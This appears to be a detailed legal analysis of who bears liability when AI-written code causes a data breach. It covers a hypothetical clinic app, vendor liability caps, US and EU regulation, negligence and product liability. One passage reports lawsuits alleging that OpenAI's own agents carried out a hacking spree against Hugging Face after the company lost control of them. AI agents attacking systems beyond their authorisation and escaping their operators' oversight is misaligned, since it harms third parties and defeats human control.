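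Gross negligence is an extreme lack of care. The liability caps in Anysphere's and OpenAI's business contracts don't apply to it, although Anysphere's customers still can't recover lost revenue. Anthropic makes no such exception, but its limits apply only as far as the law permits, and California law governs its contracts with US customers. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a case about a child who drowned at a summer camp, California's supreme court refused to let a liability release excuse gross negligence. It is less clear whether that reasoning would defeat a cap on what a company can recover for financial losses.

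The clinic firm could argue that vendors know about the problem. Deng and colleagues found broken access control in 64% of the apps they audited, so a vendor that sells an app builder with no check for it looks careless. But a vendor that runs some kind of scan and gives some warning can reasonably deny *extreme* carelessness.

A court can also refuse to enforce a term as unconscionable, but usually only if the process was unfair and the result is very one-sided. The firm had no chance to negotiate, and Treude notes that some developers see the terms only when they create an account. Still, courts rarely accept this argument from businesses. Under section 2-719 of the Code, excluding damages for personal injury from consumer goods is presumed unconscionable, but excluding damages for commercial losses is not. The construction company in *Mortenson* argued unconscionability and lost.

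Consumers have more protection. Massachusetts, for example, doesn't let sellers of consumer goods disclaim the implied warranties, and both Anthropic and Anysphere acknowledge that some laws bar such disclaimers. This might help a parent who builds an app for a school sports team, if a court treats the assistant as a good. It would do little for the clinic firm, which is a business. (European law goes further and stops makers from excluding product liability by contract.)

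The biggest gap in the vendor's protection is that its cap doesn't bind people who never accepted the terms, such as the patients or the clinics, if they find a legal ground to sue. The vendor could then demand the money from the firm under the indemnity, but it would recover only what the firm could pay. If the vendor owes patients $400,000 and the firm has $150,000 left, the vendor must cover at least $250,000 itself.

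### Are the terms reasonable?

The best argument for the limits is that they keep prices down. Suppose one customer in 1,000 has a $2 million breach each year because of the assistant's code. A vendor that paid for all of those breaches would need another $2,000 a year from every customer, on top of the $2,400 the clinic firm pays now. Someone making a recipe site would help pay for the clinic's risk unless the vendor could tell the two apart. Often it can't, because an assistant that suggests a few lines of code may lack information about where they will run. Anthropic tells consumers that it wouldn't offer the service on these terms without the limits.

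The duty to review also makes sense for professional programmers. They can read an access rule, and they know what the software is for. If the vendor paid for every flaw they missed, they would have less reason to check the code.

These arguments are much weaker for platforms that build whole apps for people who can't program. Lovable's users are supposed to review and test the output independently, but many chose Lovable because they can't write software. OpenAI's *Understanding responsibilities for your ChatGPT Sites* advises users to make sure a site behaves as they expect before publishing it. The clinic app would pass that check because it looks fine in use.

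TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps* reports that 170 of 1,645 Lovable apps, about one in ten, had critical flaws. The education app mentioned earlier that leaked data, which Lovable had showcased, contained 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical. According to TechRadar, Lovable answered that users should take more care, which is a weak response given how common critical flaws were and that Lovable had itself promoted one of the flawed apps.

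Customers also can't easily shop for better terms, because the main vendors' terms are so similar. The low price therefore doesn't show that customers knowingly chose to carry the risk.

Coding agents make review harder even for professionals. Under Anysphere's terms, a customer who turns on a feature that runs generated code without anyone confirming it accepts all the risks, expressly including "security vulnerabilities". OpenAI makes users of its agents responsible for oversight that suits the task. Treude objects that terms like these treat whatever an agent does as the user's own act. That was accurate when a programmer accepted one suggestion at a time, but it fits badly when an agent plans a change, edits many files and puts the result online.

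Treude suggests that tools should record the prompts, the agent's actions and the model version, so that customers can realistically do the checks their contracts already require. This would help a software team with time to read the record much more than it would help the clinic firm, where nobody reads much of the code.

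## What does the company that shipped the code owe?

The vendor's contract leaves the clinic firm with nearly all of its $2 million loss, and the firm can't use that contract against patients or regulators, who never agreed to it. The firm owes them duties because it holds the records, and it would owe the same duties if its own staff had written all the code.

Thieves stole the personal data of about 62,000 employees of UPMC, a Pennsylvania hospital group. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), the state's supreme court held that an employer that collects such data and stores it on internet-connected computers must take reasonable care to protect it. The court's reasoning doesn't depend on who programmed the computers.

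California's section 1714.46 bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, but they can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026). The clinic firm can therefore present evidence that the company selling the assistant was at fault, even though it can't blame the assistant itself.

### Duties and fines

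The broadest US duty comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. The FTC used it against Nomad, which ran a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains. In June 2022, Nomad released what the FTC called "inadequately tested code" in its complaint, and hackers soon used a flaw in it to take about $186 million. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Privacy Tip 472* (2025), the FTC alleges that Nomad released the code despite a warning about the testing.

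The FTC's case against Nomad is probably the closest match to launching an app with unchecked code, though nobody has blamed AI for Nomad's flaw. The FTC charged Nomad with misrepresenting its security and, separately, with failing to use reasonable software development practices. The clinic firm could therefore face a charge even if it had never promised good security. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10-Year Information Security Consent Orders* describes the terms Nomad agreed to instead, including a security program and regular outside assessments.

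States can demand money from a company after a breach. Illuminate Education, which makes software for schools, lost the data of 10.1 million students to a hacker after ignoring warnings about its security, according to the FTC. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Enters into Settlement in First Action* (2025) reports that California, New York and Connecticut obtained $5.1 million from the company. Every US state also requires companies to notify people after certain breaches. Baker McKenzie's *Federal and Multistate Enforcement Against EdTech Provider* notes that Illuminate told some districts and families nearly two years late, although some of its contracts promised notice within 24 to 48 hours.

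HIPAA, which governs health records, binds clinics and their "business associates", the companies that handle patient data for them. The clinic firm is almost certainly a business associate. The closest real case is Deer Oaks, which provides psychiatric care in nursing homes. A coding error in a trial version of its patient portal left discharge summaries open to the internet for about 17 months, according to the US health department, HHS. The error exposed 35 people, and a separate hack in 2023 led Deer Oaks to notify another 171,871. HHS found that Deer Oaks had never properly analyzed the risks to its patient data. HHS (2026) reached a similar finding about MMG Fusion, a software supplier to dental practices, after a breach affecting 15 million people.

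In Europe, Article 32 of the GDPR requires security that suits the risk. It applies to the organization that decides how to use personal data (the controller) and to any company that handles the data on its behalf (the processor). The UK kept the rule after leaving the EU. In 2022 hackers entered the systems of Advanced Computer Software, a processor for the National Health Service, through a customer account that lacked a second login step. They took data that included instructions for entering the homes of 890 people receiving care. ICO's *Software provider fined £3m following 2022 ransomware attack* (2025) reports that the UK regulator had planned to fine Advanced £6.09 million but reduced the fine to about £3 million, partly because the company had worked with the police and the health service. It was the regulator's first fine on a processor under the UK GDPR, according to Clifford Chance's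 *ICO fines processor after inadequate security measures lead to widespread disruption* (2025).

| Company | Paid to | People affected | Payment | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illuminate | Three US states | 10.1 million nationwide | $5.1 million | At least $0.50 |
| Deer Oaks | HHS | About 172,000 | $225,000 | $1.31 |
| MMG Fusion | HHS | 15 million | $10,000 | Under $0.001 |
| Advanced | UK regulator | 79,404 | £3,076,320 | £38.74 |

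The number of victims clearly doesn't determine how much a company pays. MMG paid so little because HHS took its finances into account. The clinic firm's hypothetical $200,000 fine is close to what Deer Oaks paid. At Advanced's rate per victim, the fine would be about £1.9 million, which a regulator would be unlikely to demand from a firm of five people.

### What patients can win in court

Patients can't sue under HIPAA, so they rely mainly on claims of negligence, broken promises and violations of state privacy laws. In federal court they first need standing, which requires a concrete injury. The Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that people whose credit reports had never gone to a third party lacked standing. Lower courts have since disagreed about whether a data theft is a concrete injury before anyone misuses the data.

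A federal appeals court took a middle position in October 2025 in a case against the insurer Elephant. Baird Holm's *An Update as to Standing in Data Breach Class Actions* explains that two of the four plaintiffs had standing because their driver's license numbers had appeared on the dark web. The parties settled after the case reached the Supreme Court, according to Mealey's *High Court Dismisses Cert Petition Seeking Review Of Data Breach Standing Decision* (2026), so the disagreement remains.

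Patients have a better chance of establishing standing to sue in the western states. *Ninth Circuit Holds Disclosure of Health Information Can Establish Standing* (Elbert, Rozen and Kiefer, 2026) describes a case in which a health plan administrator emailed a spreadsheet of members' medical claims to other members. The appeals court held that the disclosure alone was enough for standing, partly because it resembled a traditional breach of confidence. The court left open whether patients can sue when an outsider gets into a system but nobody can tell whether their data was viewed or taken.

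That gap could make the clinic firm's logs important. If they record the download of all 50,000 rows, the patients have a fairly good case for standing. If the firm kept no logs, it may have a better defense against the patients but a worse one against HHS, because HIPAA presumes a breach unless the firm can show a low probability that anyone compromised the data.

Patients who have standing can still lose their negligence claim. In May 2026 a Michigan judge accepted that victims of a ransomware attack on a staffing company had standing but dismissed their negligence claim. Inside Class Actions' *Standing Found but Negligence Fails* (2026) reports that the victims had to show a present injury that wouldn't have happened without the breach, and that fraud soon after a breach wasn't enough. A clinic patient whose identity is stolen would have to rule out every other company that has leaked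 the same details. The judge also rejected a breach of confidence claim, because a company that suffers a theft hasn't disclosed anything. The clinic patients could answer that the app sent their records to any user who requested them, which looks much more like disclosure.

Maatman and Riley, whose law firm defends companies, report in *DMCAR Trend #6* that about 1,822 data privacy class actions were filed in 2025 and that defendants succeeded on 67.5% of motions to dismiss, counting partial wins. Of 222 rulings, judges dismissed 81 cases completely, narrowed 69 and let 72 continue in full, so about 64% survived at least in part.

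Hardly any of the surviving cases get much further. In 2025, courts ruled only three times on class certification, which is a judge's permission to sue for the whole group, and plaintiffs won once. In a case against the owner of the Chili's restaurants, the judge refused certification because each customer would need separate proof of what happened to their card. Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore prefer to settle before a certification ruling, and companies often pay to avoid further legal costs. With so few rulings, settlement is the most likely outcome, though nobody seems to have tracked how every surviving case ends.

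The sums per person are small. Data Breach Cost's *Class-action breach settlements* lists $380.5 million for 147 million people at the credit bureau Equifax, or $2.59 each, and $115 million for 78.8 million people at the health insurer Anthem, or $1.46 each. Yet OpenClassActions' *Data Breach Class Action* gives a usual cash payment of about $25 to $150. The two figures fit together because most people never file a claim. If 3% of the clinic patients claimed $50 each, the firm would pay:

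50,000 × 3% × $50 = $75,000, or $1.50 per patient

Even at $5 per patient, the total would be $250,000 before lawyers' fees, compared with $400,000 of harm. Smaller cases can settle for more per person, so this is only a rough guide.

State law can greatly change how much the company owes. California's medical privacy law allows patients to recover $1,000 each for a negligent release of their records, without proving harm, and it can apply to companies that offer health software. If all 50,000 patients could claim under it, the company would owe $50 million. But a California appeals court held in *Sutter Health v. Superior Court* (2014) that patients must show someone actually viewed their records, which is hard to prove for each person in a stolen database table.

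Patients in the EU can bring a claim more easily. Article 82 of the GDPR lets them seek compensation from controllers and processors, including for distress. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's top court held that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage, and that the organization has to prove its security was adequate. In a 2024 case about data copied from Facebook, Germany's highest civil court held that losing control of the data is damage in itself, and suggested about €100 in compensation. A processor such as the clinic firm can avoid liability only by showing that it wasn't responsible for the damage or that it followed both the controller's instructions and its own duties.

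### What counts as reasonable care with AI-written code?

US negligence law has no separate standard for AI-written code. Judges sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which treats a defendant as careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose the clinic app has a 1% chance of a $2 million breach, an expected loss of $20,000. Logging in as two test patients costs almost nothing. A $10,000 penetration test is worthwhile if it removes more than half of the risk, but paying someone $40,000 to read every line isn't. On these invented figures, the firm was careless because it didn't test the app, though it didn't need to read most of the code.

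Lawyers' advice in 2026 went further. McDonald Hopkins recommends security reviews, vulnerability scans, penetration tests and code review by experienced developers, along with written AI policies and staff training. A five-person firm, unlike a bank, would have to choose among these. Erin Prest, a cybersecurity lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Law, recommends saving prompts and outputs as a record for litigation, and using AI where a flaw is less likely to affect the entire business. Her second suggestion more or less rules out using AI to build the clinic app.

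Saving the prompts is good advice for a careful company, but the record can also be evidence of carelessness. For example, it may contain the assistant's warning about an access rule, followed by the founder's instruction to publish. A company that deletes the record once a lawsuit looks likely can face court penalties.

The French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, published joint recommendations on coding assistants in 2024. The agencies advised developers to check and understand generated code, and advised companies to expand their security review as the tools increase output. The recommendations don't bind anyone, but a patient's expert witness could cite them as evidence of what careful companies do.

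A patient's lawyer would have good grounds to argue that shipping unreviewed AI code is itself evidence of negligence. The vendor's terms told the firm to review the output, and broken access control is so common in vibe-coded apps that the risk was easy to foresee. But the patient must also show that a review would probably have prevented the breach. This is easy for the clinic app, because a test with two accounts would have revealed the problem at once. It is much harder when the flaw is obscure and experienced programmers also miss it.

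The firm might reply that a second AI model had reviewed the code. This defense should get stronger as models get better at finding flaws, and it would be odd for a court to prefer a human reviewer to a model that catches more. For now, a patient's lawyer could quote Anthropic's advice to users that its automated security review should "complement, not replace" manual review. Shipping unreviewed code will probably count heavily against a company that holds medical records but hardly at all against one that publishes recipes.

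No court or regulator appears to have decided a case over a breach traced to AI-written code. The lawsuit that prompted the most discussion of vibe coding concerns Tea, an app where women share information about men they date. Its 2025 breach exposed about 72,000 images, including some 13,000 selfies and identity photos. Bloomberg Law's *Trouble Brews for Tea App Amid Vibe Coding Allegations* (2025) reports that plaintiffs are using the FTC Act's ban on unfair practices to support their negligence claims.

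The case may have little to do with AI. In *Official statement from Tea*, the software developer Willison doubts that vibe coding was to blame, and the exposed data dated from before February 2024, a year before the term existed. Tea asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that nobody had been injured, according to Mealey's *Women's Dating Advice App Seeks To Dismiss 'Hyperbolic' Data Hack Complaint* (2026). In *Tea Dating Advice*, the advertising watchdog TINA.org still lists the suit as pending.

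### If a contractor built the app

If the clinic firm had hired a freelancer who used the coding assistant and handed over the finished app, the patients would have the same claims against the firm. But the firm could have negotiated its contract with the freelancer, which it could not do with the vendor's. It could have asked the freelancer to promise that patients would see only their own records, to supply a test report and to carry insurance.

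Without such terms, the firm has a weaker claim. US courts have mostly declined to hold programmers to a professional standard like the one for doctors, and a federal court rejected "computer malpractice" as a claim in *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979). The economic loss rule can also block an ordinary negligence claim. A freelancer who promised to write the code by hand and secretly used AI would have broken the contract, but the firm would still have to show that this caused its loss.

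A contractor that also hosts the app takes on additional duties because it handles patient data. Regulators can pursue it directly, as they did Advanced and MMG. A contractor that never handles real patient records mostly avoids those duties. In both cases, a contractor that made generous promises to its client may owe more than it can recover from the vendor, because the vendor's liability is capped.

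### If the founder can't pay

Many vibe-coded apps have one founder and no staff. A founder who runs the app through a limited liability company usually risks only what the company owns. But that protection doesn't cover the founder's own negligence, so patients could sue the person who prompted the AI to build the app and put it online. Even if they win, they may not collect much, because a founder with $30,000 in savings can't pay a $2 million judgment, and bankruptcy usually cancels a debt for negligence.

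Regulators can at least restrict what a founder does next. After a breach at the alcohol delivery company Drizly, a 2023 FTC order required the company's chief executive to set up security programs at certain companies he might run in the future. The order may protect those companies' customers, but it doesn't compensate the Drizly customers affected by the breach.

The clinics are the next to bear liability. HIPAA requires them to notify patients, while the firm must tell the clinics within 60 days. If the firm closes, the clinics have to pay for the notification letters themselves, and patients can accuse them of carelessness for choosing an app without asking whether anyone had tested it.

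## Can the loss be passed to the coding tool's vendor under US law?

Probably only a small part of the loss can be passed to the vendor. No court has yet ruled on a breach traced to AI-written code, so the best guides are cases about ordinary software with security holes or bad updates. They suggest that a lawsuit by the clinic app's patients could survive its early stages, when the judge assumes their allegations are true, and still produce very little money. The firm has more to claim than the patients, but it accepted a contract that caps its claim at $2,400.

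### Does the vendor owe the patients a duty?

A negligence claim fails unless the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care. Companies generally owe this duty to people their own conduct puts at risk, but US courts hesitate to make a company protect strangers from someone else's crime. They usually look for a special relationship between the company and the victim, and the patients never dealt with the vendor.

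The people whose data leaked from Accellion's file-transfer software were in much the same position. Accellion sold the software to organizations, hackers exploited vulnerabilities in it, and the victims sued Accellion. Inside Class Actions (2024) reports that a federal judge in California applied a four-part test and let the negligence claim continue. The victims depended on Accellion because they couldn't have protected themselves by being careful. Accellion controlled and profited from the product. The duty was also limited to people whose data went through the product.

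The clinic patients depended on the vendor in a similar way, and the vendor also made money. The vendor's best reply is that Accellion controlled the program the hackers attacked, while here the clinic firm could change or withdraw its app at any time. It would add that an assistant can write any kind of software, so a duty to everyone whose data that software might hold would cover a large part of the population.

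Both replies are weaker for a platform that also hosts the app, because it can take the app offline and can tell from the customer's request roughly whose data is at risk. A vendor whose tool only suggests lines of code in a programmer's editor has a much better defense.

The largest case of this kind is about MOVEit, a file-transfer program from Progress Software. In 2023 the hacker group Cl0p used a SQL injection flaw in MOVEit to steal data from thousands of organizations. Law360's *IN RE: MOVEit Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* records that in summer 2025 a federal judge in Massachusetts narrowed the case but let negligence claims continue against Progress and four groups of companies that had used the program. Negligence requires a duty of care, so the judge must have found one at least plausible.

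MOVEit is a closer parallel for the clinic firm than for the vendor of a coding assistant, because Progress shipped a finished program with a SQL injection flaw in it. The organizations that used MOVEit are like the clinics. Coding assistants also write SQL injection flaws, but their vendors are in the position of whoever made the tools that Progress' programmers used, and the case doesn't seem to involve any claim against those toolmakers.

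### Does the economic loss rule bar the claim?

Even if they establish a duty, the patients have to get past the economic loss rule, since most of what they lost is money and time. The rule is sensible because businesses can decide by contract who bears a financial risk, and because without some limit a single careless act could make a company liable for an almost endless chain of losses. In *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets* (2018), a federal appeals court rejected negligence claims by banks that had lost money after hackers stole card data from a grocery chain. The card networks' contracts already covered such losses.

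That reasoning doesn't apply well to patients, because they had no contract with the vendor and no chance to negotiate one. In *Dittman*, the case about the hospital group's employees, Pennsylvania's supreme court also held that the rule doesn't bar a claim for financial loss if the duty exists independently of any contract. The outcome therefore depends heavily on which state's law applies. Law360's *Data Breach Case Against Allegheny Health Mostly Advances* reports that a federal judge in Pennsylvania has let most of a class action continue against a health system and its information technology vendor. Such a vendor usually works much more closely with patients' records than the maker of a coding assistant does.

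The patients could also avoid the rule by suing over their lost privacy instead of lost money. This partly worked in the Accellion case. According to Kilpatrick Townsend's *California federal court certifies customer-specific data breach litigation subclasses seeking nominal damages* (2025), the judge accepted the disclosure of private information as an injury that everyone in a group could share, but found that the time people had spent, the cost of credit monitoring and the lost value of their data all depended on individual circumstances. The groups could therefore seek only nominal damages, a token sum that is often $1 per person.

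At $1 each, the 50,000 clinic patients would get $50,000 for $400,000 of harm. The Accellion plaintiffs used a new expert to try to add the cost of identity protection, but the judge refused in July 2026, according to Mealey's *Motion To Modify Class Certification Denied In Data Breach Class Action* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird sees the case as a sign that plaintiffs across the country still struggle to find a measure of damages that works for a whole class.

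The judge also split the victims into a separate group for each Accellion customer, although every customer had used the same product. Coding assistants write different code for each customer, so one large suit over all the flawed apps built with a vendor's tool would be even harder to bring. Lawyers would probably have to sue app by app, and few apps hold enough data to make a separate suit worthwhile.

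### Can the firm get past its cap?

The firm's claim is much bigger and includes $1.1 million of its own losses and up to $500,000 that it may owe the clinics. But the economic loss rule is meant for this situation, because the losses are financial and the firm has a contract with the vendor. The firm's best hope is to prove gross negligence, which some of the caps don't cover and which courts in some states won't let a contract excuse.

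Delta Air Lines is trying to pass a loss to one of its software vendors, the security company CrowdStrike. In July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers, and Delta canceled about 7,000 flights. Delta puts its loss at $500 million, while CrowdStrike says it owes less than $10 million, according to Fortune (2024). In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled that Delta could try to prove gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025).

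Delta's main allegation is that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on one computer. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* quotes the ruling, which relied on this claim. The judge also noted that CrowdStrike's president had said the company did something "horribly wrong".

The clinic firm could similarly argue that a platform that built and published the app could have run the simple test with two patient accounts. The comparison with CrowdStrike is imperfect because CrowdStrike sent the same update to everyone, so one test would have protected every customer. A coding assistant writes a new access rule for each app, and the vendor would have to test them all.

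Delta hasn't won anything yet. According to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, Georgia judges can dismiss a case at this stage only if they are certain that no claim could succeed. 2LT reports that CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the court to find Delta's case weak or to limit damages to a few million dollars. *Commitments and Contingencies*, in the annual report CrowdStrike filed in March 2026, says the two sides were still exchanging evidence.

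The report also lists about $178 million of expenses, after insurance, from the incident and related matters over two fiscal years. A software company can evidently spend a great deal on a bad release without losing a case. But those expenses followed one enormous failure with an obvious cause. A vendor whose assistant contributes to hundreds of small breaches may never face comparable expenses, because each breached firm has a cap on what it can recover and little money for lawyers.

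The airlines' passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, so no cap applied to them, but they still lost. CrowdStrike reports that a federal court in Texas dismissed their suit because federal airline law overrides state claims about airline services. The Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld the dismissal in May without giving reasons. Airline law wouldn't block a suit by clinic patients, but the case doesn't help them because it left open whether a software company owes a duty to people it has no contract with.

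### Is a coding assistant a product?

To use strict product liability, the patients would have to show that the vendor sold a product. The *Restatement*, an influential summary of US law, defines products as physical goods and other things that people buy and use in a similar way. A coding assistant seems fairly similar because the vendor sells the same tool to everyone, and customers can't inspect or change how it works.

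The vendor would argue that it provides a service that produces text, and courts generally don't treat the contents of text as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on a mushroom guide, and a federal appeals court held that product liability doesn't cover the ideas in a book. But the same court suggested that software that fails to do its job might be treated differently. That seems right for an access rule, because the database runs the rule without a person first reading it and deciding whether to follow it.

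The best-known ruling on AI as a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims continue to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas or expressions in the chatbot's messages. The judge also let claims continue against Google as an alleged component supplier. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

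*Garcia* would help patients who blame the assistant's design, such as its publishing apps without testing whether users can access each other's data. It would help them less if they blamed only the faulty rule, which the vendor could call the assistant's "expression". The part of the ruling about Google could matter to model developers, which supply the main component of many coding assistants.

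Delta also brought a strict product liability claim, but reports conflict on what happened to it. Transportation Today says the judge dismissed it, while ch-aviation says everything continued except two claims that were withdrawn. Either way, it's hard to rely on Delta's case as authority that software is a product.

Strict product liability would be little help in most data breaches, because it covers physical injury and property damage, and the economic loss rule also applies to it. *Garcia* involved a death, whereas most of the clinic's 50,000 patients lost time, money or privacy. The doctrine could help a patient whose violent former partner found her address in the stolen table and attacked her.

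### Was there a defect and a safer design?

A patient who gets this far must show a defect, which in many states means showing that the vendor could reasonably have chosen a safer design. There is some good evidence that a safer design was possible, since Deng and colleagues more than halved the rate at which flaws came back by adding a few words about production to the request.

An automatic test with two accounts might be better still. On the earlier assumption that breaches cost an average of $2,000 per customer each year, a $50 test that prevented only a tenth of those losses would save $200. (The $50 is invented, and a real test might cost more or break some apps.)

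The vendor would argue that no known design removes the problem. Security instructions barely helped in *Broken by Default*, and even the best models in Veracode's October tests failed more than a quarter of the tasks. This argument works fairly well against a claim that the assistant should never write a bad rule, but poorly against a claim that the vendor skipped a simple check that would have caught this one. The vendor also can't rely only on the warning in its terms, because courts generally don't accept a warning as a substitute for a reasonable safer design.

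A more inventive argument avoids the question of design by claiming a manufacturing defect, which means that an item differs from what its maker intended. If a bottling plant fills a million good bottles and one that explodes, the maker is liable for the bad one however careful it was. Similarly, if a coding assistant writes the right rule nine times in ten, the wrong one could be called a manufacturing defect.

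The vendor would argue that it sold every customer the same coding assistant, not the code that led to the breach, and that everyone knows these tools make mistakes. This defense will probably succeed if the customer is a professional programmer who expected to correct the code. It's less convincing if the vendor promised a finished app to someone who can't program.

### Do the firm's mistake and the thief's crime let the vendor off?

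The vendor will say that the breach was caused by the firm, which published an app it hadn't tested, and by a thief, who broke the law.

Blaming the thief is the weaker excuse. A crime doesn't normally break the chain of causation if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Access rules exist to keep people out of other people's records, so theft of those records is about the most foreseeable result of getting a rule wrong. Cl0p's data theft didn't get Progress out of the MOVEit litigation.

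A better argument for the vendor is that the firm failed to test the code. The vendor told its customers to review the code, and California's supreme court accepted in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016) that a supplier can sometimes rely on a knowledgeable buyer to pass on warnings about a dangerous material. But the supplier's reliance has to be reasonable, and that is much easier to argue when the customer is a bank's software team than when the customer can't program.

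When several companies are careless, courts usually divide the blame among them. In the MOVEit litigation, the judge kept Progress in the case. The judge also found it plausible that the companies using its program had failed to protect people's data, according to Hagens Berman's *Court Responds to Defendants' Requests to Dismiss Bellwether Complaint* (2025), a page by lawyers for the plaintiffs. Kilpatrick Townsend notes that the Accellion judge saw no problem with victims suing both Accellion and its customers over the same injury.

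How the blame is divided matters most when the firm has no money. Suppose the patients could prove all $400,000 of their harm ($250,000 in financial loss and $150,000 in distress), and the jury put 20% of the blame on the vendor.

- In California, each defendant can owe all of the financial harm but only its own share of the distress. The vendor could have to pay $250,000 + 20% × $150,000 = $280,000.
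- In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the vendor would owe 20% × $400,000 = $80,000.

The firm's own claim is weaker. In most states, a plaintiff who bears more than half the blame for a loss recovers nothing in negligence, and a jury could easily blame the firm that much for putting medical records in an untested app.

Patients can also lose on causation by suing too early. Cl0p attacked MOVEit in May 2023 but didn't release the data until August 15. In February 2026 the judge dismissed two suits against companies affected by the hack because the plaintiffs had filed before that date and so couldn't plausibly connect any harm to the breach, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Tosses All MOVEit Suits Filed Before Cl0p Published Data* (2026). The Accellion judge, however, accepted the disclosure itself as an injury. If the clinic thief keeps the table private, the patients'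 case may depend on which approach their judge takes.

Most of the money in the MOVEit litigation has so far come from the companies that handled the data. Law360's case page lists six settlements up to April 2026, worth about $31.4 million in total, and none was by Progress. Bank of America and the accounting firm EY, for example, agreed to pay $2.5 million to nearly 200,000 people, or about $12.50 each. Progress may still pay, but after nearly three years the software's users had paid first, and the clinic firm probably would too.

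### Can the vendor blame the AI?

In California, the loss can't be passed to the vendor, at least not directly. Section 1714.46, the state's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, and applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* defines AI as any machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce output that can affect "physical or virtual environments". A coding assistant fits that definition, so the model developer, the vendor and the clinic firm would all lose the defense that the AI acted autonomously.

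However, the law doesn't make anyone liable. A plaintiff in a negligence case must still prove a duty, a breach of it, causation and damages, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The bill's supporters also seem to have had harms other than security breaches in mind. In the Office of Assemblymember Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the bill's author cites AI that coaxed children into self-harm.

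Under the law's text on FindLaw, a coding vendor can still use the defenses it would most want: causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. It can't argue that the model wrote the rule by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen that the model would write this rule. These arguments are very close, and judges will have to distinguish between them. The foreseeability argument should fail for common flaws such as broken access control, which vendors know their tools produce. It might work for a strange flaw that no tester had seen before.

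Courts elsewhere have also held companies responsible for their AI's statements without a special law. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a June 2026 German ruling that made Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. Google argued that users could check the answers and knew not to trust AI blindly, but the court rejected this and treated the summaries as Google's own. Schneier also cites Air Canada, which had to honor a discount its chatbot had promised, despite arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

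The German court's answer to "users can check for themselves" would help the clinic firm, since vendors argue much the same about code. But the ruling doesn't bind US courts, and it concerned statements that Google showed to the public under its own name, as the clinic firm did with its app. Schneier argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, which in the clinic case could easily mean the firm.

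Internet companies often rely on Section 230, a US law that protects them from liability for information that someone else provides. It probably wouldn't help a coding vendor much, because the vendor's own assistant wrote the faulty rule. The vendor would have to argue that the code came from the customer's request, but the customer didn't request that rule.

### The suits over OpenAI's own agents

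Two suits filed in autumn 2026 over the July Hugging Face break-in may test some of these theories before a case about a vibe-coded app does. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued in September, and California's attorney general sued in November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a claim against conduct that harms the community as a whole. It accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly lacked proper oversight when it tested models it knew were dangerous. That wording seems meant for a defendant that can no longer blame an autonomous AI but can still dispute foreseeability.

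According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, asked the company for comment but reported no reply on the day the state announced its suit. Neither case appears to have produced a ruling by early December.

A win for California wouldn't make vendors liable for their customers' flawed code, because OpenAI ran these agents itself. Unlike the clinic firm's vendor, OpenAI can't blame a customer or an outside criminal, or rely on a liability cap.

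A state could sue a vendor for advertising its apps as secure while knowing that many let strangers read other people's records. An attorney general who seeks penalties and a court order doesn't need to prove what each victim lost, so the suit would mostly avoid the economic loss rule and the problems with class damages. The patients would still have to seek compensation from the firm.

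## What must software makers answer for under European law?

European law removes several protections that a coding vendor has in the United States. Software counts as a product, a contract can't cap what a victim recovers, and a thief's crime doesn't reduce the maker's liability. But the rules compensate only certain kinds of harm, and they exclude the most common result of a breach, which is a stranger getting a copy of someone's records.

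These rules come from *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, known as the Product Liability Directive, which imposes strict product liability. Each EU country must pass its own law to implement the directive, and Article 3 forbids countries to make their rules stricter or milder than the directive's unless the directive allows it.

The directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive. An update can bring older software under the new rules if it is a "substantial modification", which makes the result a new product. If the clinic firm launched its app in 2025 and adds a prescription feature in 2027, the update probably qualifies.

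Article 4 lists software as a product. The recitals, explanatory notes that guide courts, add that this applies whether customers install the software or use it over the internet. The clinic app is therefore a product, and the five-person firm is its manufacturer. Giving the app away wouldn't change that, as long as the firm did so in the course of business.

Article 2 excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the firm built a hobbyist's free login code into its app, the firm, not the hobbyist, would be liable for a defect in that code.

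### Which losses count

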